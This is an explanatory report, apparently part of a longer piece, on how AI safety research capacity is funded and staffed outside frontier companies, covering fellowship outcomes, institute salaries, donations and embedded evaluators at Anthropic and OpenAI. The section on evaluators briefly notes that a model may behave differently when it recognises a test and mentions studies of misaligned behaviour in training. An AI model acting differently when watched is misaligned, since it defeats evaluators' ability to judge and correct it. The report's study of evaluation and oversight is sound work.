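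## How institutions outside the companies build and keep research capacity

Safety researchers who don't want to work for a frontier company need another employer with enough money, computing power and access to models for their research. In the autumn of 2026 a few nonprofits gained much closer access to the companies' internal models, but experienced staff are harder to get.

### Where training programmes send their graduates

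MATS is the largest fellowship that trains new safety researchers, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Fellows work for 12 weeks with a mentor, often from one of the companies, nonprofits or government institutes that later hire them.

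MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded safety startups that are still active. Alumni started Apollo Research, among other organisations. The 80% figure for alumni in safety work, mentioned earlier, includes people both at frontier companies and elsewhere, so it can't show whether the programme makes the field more concentrated.

In 2024, 72 alumni responded to a MATS survey, 46% of those who had been through its first four programmes. 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, 29% did alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on capabilities. The 49% includes nonprofit staff as well as most of the alumni on companies' safety teams, so it doesn't show how many worked outside the companies. People who had left the field may also have been less likely to respond.

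*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, has a table with a column for frontier companies. Adding up the table's cohorts gives 106 alumni, of whom 95% worked at a safety organisation and 81% at a "frontier lab". These categories evidently overlap, and the text gives a lower range for safety organisations than the table does, so the 81% isn't a usable estimate of the companies' share.

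Someone who checked the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, had jobs at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The estimate is rough and partly based on AI tools and personal judgement, but it suggests that few fellows go straight into capabilities work. Of 36 MATS fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024, 33% were doing independent research within five months, 22% were studying for doctorates, 17% had no job yet and 6%, or two people, worked at technical safety organisations. Neither count has a separate figure for governments.

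Kidd said that employers have money and vacancies but find few applicants who meet their standards. Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff most want people who can manage researchers and understand the research. Frontier companies seem to be short of such managers too, since Kidd had heard of one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 direct reports.

He also said this team was tripling in size every year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. If a company team and a nonprofit both started with 20 people and grew at those rates, they would have 180 and 80 people after two years. The nonprofit's share of the combined total would fall from 50% to 31%, even if neither hired from the other.

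### Staffing a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff at salaries far below the companies'. Its salaries are more likely limited by what a government can justify paying its employees than by its total budget of £66 million a year. Paying 100 people £145,000 each, the top of its advertised range, would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of that budget. The institute could double those salaries and still have more than half of its budget left for computing, grants and other staff.

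Low pay matters less if staff stay longer, because an institute then has fewer people to replace. A hypothetical institute with 100 technical staff who stay for three years on average has to hire about 33 people a year to remain the same size, which is more than a quarter of a MATS cohort. If they stayed for five years, it would need to hire only 20. A government institute might therefore gain more from keeping its staff a little longer than from recruiting harder.

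The US institute has had less continuity. Since Paul Christiano joined in 2024, the government has renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has also had changes of leadership. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted reports that Chris Fall would be its new director.

### How many researchers a grant can support

Nonprofits depend mostly on donations. METR lists foundations, pooled funds, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a great deal of money to fund safety work, and that about a dozen venture capital firms now specialise in safety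 startups.

A grant goes much further outside the companies. If a donor gives S dollars and a researcher costs c dollars a year, the number of researchers the grant can support for five years is

n = S / 5c

For a grant of $100 million, using the pay figures from earlier sections and $1.35 to the pound:

| Pay level | Cost per researcher per year | Researchers supported for five years |
|---|---|---|
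| Alan Turing Institute research associate, middle of the range | $65,000 | 308 |
| AI Security Institute, middle of the range | $142,000 | 141 |
| METR, middle of the range | $350,000 | 57 |
| Anthropic, average compensation cost for all staff | $1.28 million | 16 |

The first three rows cover only salaries. If benefits, managers, offices and computing added 50% to the cost, each row would fund a third fewer researchers, leaving 38 at METR's pay. That is still more than twice as many as at Anthropic's average, which includes shares but not computing. The comparison also assumes a nonprofit can find 38 good researchers, which is doubtful given Kidd's account of the job market.

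### Donations of company shares

Anthropic's employees could become some of the field's largest donors. Under the matching scheme described earlier, a relatively early employee who had $4 million in shares and pledged half could send $8 million to charity, enough to pay four or five people for five years at METR's mid-range salary.

The stock market listing makes these pledges easier to turn into cash. A charity with shares in a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell them, but it can sell listed shares once any restrictions end. Until then, the value of a pledge will still move with the share price, so a charity that hires staff in expectation of the money risks receiving less than it planned for.

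One objection is that donors who owe their wealth to one company could end up shaping the whole field. A hundred donors like the one above could pay for about 457 researchers, compared with the 535 on the 2025 list who work outside the three largest frontier companies. These donors might favour the kinds of research that Anthropic already values, and groups hoping for their money might hesitate to criticise Anthropic even if no donor asked them to.

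Donors who have sold their Anthropic shares no longer lose money when the company does badly, and a hundred individuals will probably disagree more than the staff of one large foundation. Many of the groups they would support might otherwise get nothing. Recipients can also refuse donations. METR cannot accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction, which makes sense for an organisation that judges those companies. A university group that develops general methods has less reason to be so strict. But even after selling their shares, donors who spent years at the same company may still share its view of which problems matter.

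Companies also pay for outside work directly. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. At METR's mid-range salary, $1 billion would pay 571 people for five years, nearly as many as the whole 2025 list. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in AI, since it helps businesses and governments use it.

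### Computing power for outsiders

Each MATS fellow gets $12,000 for computing, about two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on the nine Claude agents in its study of weak supervision. Outsiders can therefore afford many small experiments, but production-scale experiments usually require public computing like the AI Security Institute's, or help from a company.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. The tokens cost a company little and save METR a good deal of money. METR depends on the companies to some degree, because if one withdrew its tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less research.

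### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside a company before it is released. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

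In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. They have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as evaluators.

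OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its reports. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and saved copies from training | Two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
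| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitoring planned | METR publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
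| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

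Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but considered the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. Transluce's agreement is explicitly a first step, and a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027, so it is too soon to say whether OpenAI will eventually keep the pledge.

### Who controls what the public learns

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. But a company can still withhold most of the evidence for them, as Anthropic did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying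 it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason may well be genuine, since details of how AI speeds up research would help any competitor. But the same details can also be safety evidence, so a company that withholds them to protect its capabilities knowledge withholds the safety evidence too. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

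OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no one outside OpenAI's own governance settles them. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings.

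Evaluators can still criticise a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

### Whether access can replace employment

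For some research, access to a company's models is now almost as useful as a job there. The study of o3 required copies of the model saved during training, which only OpenAI had. Apollo Research's staff can now work with such copies without joining OpenAI, so researchers who want to study frontier models have one less reason to work for the companies that train them.

Access doesn't let evaluators change how a company trains or releases a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Transluce has only six weeks to argue for changes, far less time than an employee who stays for years. Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the October dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious about talking to them.

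Goodfire's role is closer to an internal team's, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to debug and improve training. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. The agreement gives OpenAI some of Goodfire's expertise while leaving Goodfire free to work for others.

Working inside a company could also lead to a job there, because both sides get months to find out whether they would like to work together. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce this risk if the cooling-off periods are long enough.

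The strongest doubts about these institutions concern their dependence on the companies. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and reliant on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. METR criticised Anthropic publicly in its May review, but the review does not show what METR would do if criticism put its access at risk.

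METR's size also limits how much it can do. Its website lists 25 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic are about a quarter of the total. METR has also agreed to two assessments at OpenAI. If Google and Meta each offered the same access as Anthropic, METR would need 12 more people with the experience to use it. Many of the people who could help work at universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any university as an evaluator.

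Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can decline to invite them back unless a law or binding contract prevents it.
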